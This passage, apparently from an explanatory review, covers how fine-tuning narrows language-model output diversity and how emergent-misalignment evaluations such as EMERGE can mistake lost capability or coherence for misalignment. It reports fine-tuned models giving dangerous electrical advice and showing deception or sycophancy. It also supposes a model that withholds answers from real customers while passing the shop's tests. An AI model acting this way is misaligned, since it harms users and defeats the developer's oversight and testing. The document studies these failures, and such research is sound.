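| Llama 2 7B | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.57 | 0.37, 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.42, 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36, 0.52 | 0.33, 0.51 | 0.29, 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.60, 0.44 |

For comparison, the distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26. The base Llama 2 13B was already further from Americans than the Japanese were, and the tuned model was twice as far as the Japanese, so fine-tuning worsened an existing mismatch. The one clear exception is GPT-3 on the personality test, but Sorensen and colleagues advise caution there because they couldn't confirm how OpenAI's two versions were related. None of these models was narrowly fine-tuned on one subject. Neither was Olmo 3, whose responses about contested values lost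 much of their variety in experiments by Karouzos and colleagues.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that loss of diversity should be a central concern of AI safety, because it erases minorities and gradually narrows what people can imagine. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening established that the nurse was male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples, so the model was able to write them. But it sometimes contradicted an opening such as "nurse and his partner" to make the nurse female. The experiment didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show how much of this default came from fine-tuning.

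Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose which population a model should match, but a general-purpose chatbot serves many. A model that matches a population will also often repeat its common opinions, even harmful ones. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that this kind of variety may be undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

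By Christiano's definition, the pollster's model may be inept rather than misaligned, if it is trying to represent the public and failing. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Sorensen and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for systems that work in accordance with human intentions and values. But the difference still matters in practice, because if developers trained the model towards a single best answer, greater capability would only help it give that answer more reliably. In that case "capability loss" is misleading, because the problem is what the model was trained to do.

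### Reliability that people want

Lower variety can also be an improvement. Lake and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its Chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics, with five responses per question. After fine-tuning, the average vocabulary overlap between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average length rose from 37 words to 412, and the average helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

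The base model mostly argued for yes or no, while the Chat model much more often presented both sides. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 checked for information in the base model's responses that was missing from the Chat model's. The base model responses with the most such information tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had moved much of the useful variety from between responses to within each response, a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

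This exchange benefits someone who reads a single response but not the pollster, and it isn't guaranteed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to the controversial questions overlapped even more (0.45), although they averaged only 98 words and GPT-4 rated them as having much less depth. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that ordinary alignment training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long responses usually include several perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less confident, because people tend to prefer assertive answers.

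In some tasks, more variety within each response can't make up for less variety between responses. An explanation can include several viewpoints, but a short story can't contain twenty alternative stories. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that has learned from narrow data to answer in twenty words, because its responses may be both alike and incomplete.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore judges variety by the task. Answers to a mathematics problem should agree, although different explanations may help. When language models were told which differences mattered for each task, their diversity scores correlated with human annotations at 0.93, compared with 0.81 for scores based on embeddings and 0.67 for those based on vocabulary. Even in mathematics, agreement is desirable only if the answers are correct, and reinforcement learning can make a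 model overconfident in its wrong solutions.

Jo's model trained on short answers from *Family Feud* shows that the verdict can differ between tasks. On MMLU, it became both more certain and more accurate, which is the reliability people want. Its jokes became more varied in type but consistently ended before the punchline. About a third of its stories broke off early, and more of its stories were about a girl in a village. Jo suggests that the responses got shorter because the model had learned to produce the end marker. If so, it may still be able to write punchlines, which a researcher could check by blocking the end marker so that the model continues.

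### Tests that confuse misalignment with other failures

Tests for emergent misalignment can also mistake other failures for misalignment. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026), Yixiong Hao and David Andrews fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets in medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. A language model scored the answers, as is usual in these tests, and rated some as misaligned. When Hao and Andrews read the answers, they found that many had another explanation. The fiction model drifted into storytelling when users asked for serious advice, and models trained on structured data replied in JSON or in SQL, a database language. The customer-support model assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, an error that Hao and Andrews attribute to ignorance.

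They argue that only a shift towards a generally misaligned persona should count as emergent misalignment. By this definition, a model trained on bad financial advice isn't showing emergent misalignment when it gives bad financial advice, or when it answers an open question about wishes with financial advice. The measured rates fell when they told the judge what the training data were and asked it to apply this distinction, but they still found traces of misalignment after training on finance and fiction.

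One of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment replied in a comment that their judge already had a separate category for irrelevant code. The commenter argued that these mistakes matter less for showing that the effect exists than for comparing its strength between models. That is a fair defence of the original discovery, but many later studies do compare models. The adjusted test may overlook some misaligned answers, because its judge is instructed to discount answers that resemble the training data.

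*Position*, a paper by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, argues more broadly that fine-tuning can damage a model's reasoning or its earlier safety training without giving it a harmful persona, and that few studies have checked for this with a wide range of capability tests. Misalignment rates also vary with how they are measured. When the researchers rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules about borderline scores, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the rates for two Qwen models.

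Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what effects this has, and why it happens. Most tests for emergent misalignment provide the first kind. To call a model misaligned in Christiano's sense is to make a claim about why it behaves as it does, so a count of harmful answers can't establish it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the objection that waiting for better evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring and other precautions, as long as nobody presents it as settled.

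### Measuring capability alongside misalignment

Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark EMERGE, published in November 2026, to separate these effects. Under their definition, fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment when it increases misaligned behaviour outside its own domain, in both prompts and content, and the increase reflects a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The benchmark has 3,202 test items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these controls showed almost no increase in misalignment.

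EMERGE reports the shift in a behaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the behaviour's rate before fine-tuning and r′ is its rate afterwards. A rise from 10% to 55%, for instance, is a shift of 0.5. The researchers measured capability as the average score on tests of science knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. If that score fell by more than five percentage points while misalignment rose, they flagged the result as possibly confounded. The table averages each model's results over the 13 datasets.

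| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
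| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral-3-14B lost the most capability and had the largest misalignment shift, so part of its shift may reflect lost capability. But the two Gemma 3 models had almost the same shift as each other, although only the smaller one lost capability. Lost capability therefore can't explain all the misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found that much of a model's ability to produce harmful text is separable from its general usefulness and its ability to recognise harm.

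Qwen3-8B's capability did not fall, but its share of coherent answers dropped by 26.5 percentage points. EMERGE counts an answer as coherent if a judge finds that the model understood the prompt and responded meaningfully. A model can therefore score as well as before on questions with checkable answers and still respond badly to many open-ended ones.

The misalignment rate is calculated from coherent answers only, so a loss of coherence can raise it without any new misaligned answers. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 coherent answers are misaligned, and fine-tuning makes 40 of the harmless ones incoherent but changes nothing else. The rate rises from 10% to about 17%, because 10 of the remaining 60 answers are misaligned.

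The five-point flag can also miss a loss in one ability. If instruction following falls by 12 points and the other two scores don't change, the average falls by only four. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that averages over many questions can also hide simultaneous gains and losses on individual examples.

EMERGE does not measure diversity, so it can't show whether the models' answers became more alike. But it collects ten responses to each open-ended prompt, which researchers could use to compare diversity before and after fine-tuning.

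### The same reply to three requests

In an invented example, the furniture shop fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its customer-support chats. A user then asks the model whether to report a colleague who steals food for a hungry family, and later asks for a poem about autumn and the answer to 17 × 24. The model replies to all three requests with "Thanks for getting in touch! Our team will be happy to help." This behavior is more extreme than that of the customer-support model that Hao and Andrews trained, which tried to answer the question about electricity.

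The sum is the easiest to test because it has one right answer, 408. If the model gives it when the user types "17 × 24 =" or adds a worked example, it can still multiply. For the poem, the developer could supply a first line and sample twenty continuations. If these were twenty different poems, the model had only stopped writing them by default. Nearly identical poems would show that it could still write one but had lost variety, at least from that opening.

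The ethical question has no single right answer, so how to judge the model's reply depends on what the shop wanted. If the model is only meant to handle orders, the shop may have intended a stock reply to all three requests. If the shop offers it as a general assistant, the reply fails by the standard of Overton pluralism, because it mentions none of the considerations on either side. Distributional pluralism is the wrong standard here, because someone who wants advice isn't asking for a random draw from public opinion.

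| Verdict | What would support it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | The model can't multiply or write a poem, even with examples and a supplied opening | A reworded request reliably brings back the answers |
| Changed habit | The answers return when the prompt no longer looks like a support chat | The answers stay wrong or incomplete however the user asks |
| Wrong target | The shop wanted a range of views or poems, but its training rewarded a single reply | The shop wanted a fixed reply to such requests |
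| Wanted reliability | The shop told the model to answer only questions about orders | Customers with late deliveries get the same reply |
| Misaligned intent | The model understands the request and can answer it, but withholds the answer for some other purpose | The reply depends only on how the prompt looks, not on what the model would gain by withholding an answer |

The most likely explanation is a changed habit, because mT5's labels and other models' short answers readily carried over to unrelated tasks. Concluding that the model has misaligned intent would require much more evidence. It might, for example, answer refund questions correctly in the shop's own tests but give real customers the stock reply, even though the shop had told it to help them. Even that could have an innocent explanation if the support staff in the training chats had avoided such questions, so the shop should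 read those chats first. The shop would also have to decide whose wishes count, because if it wants to discourage refunds, the model may be aligned with the shop but not with its customers.
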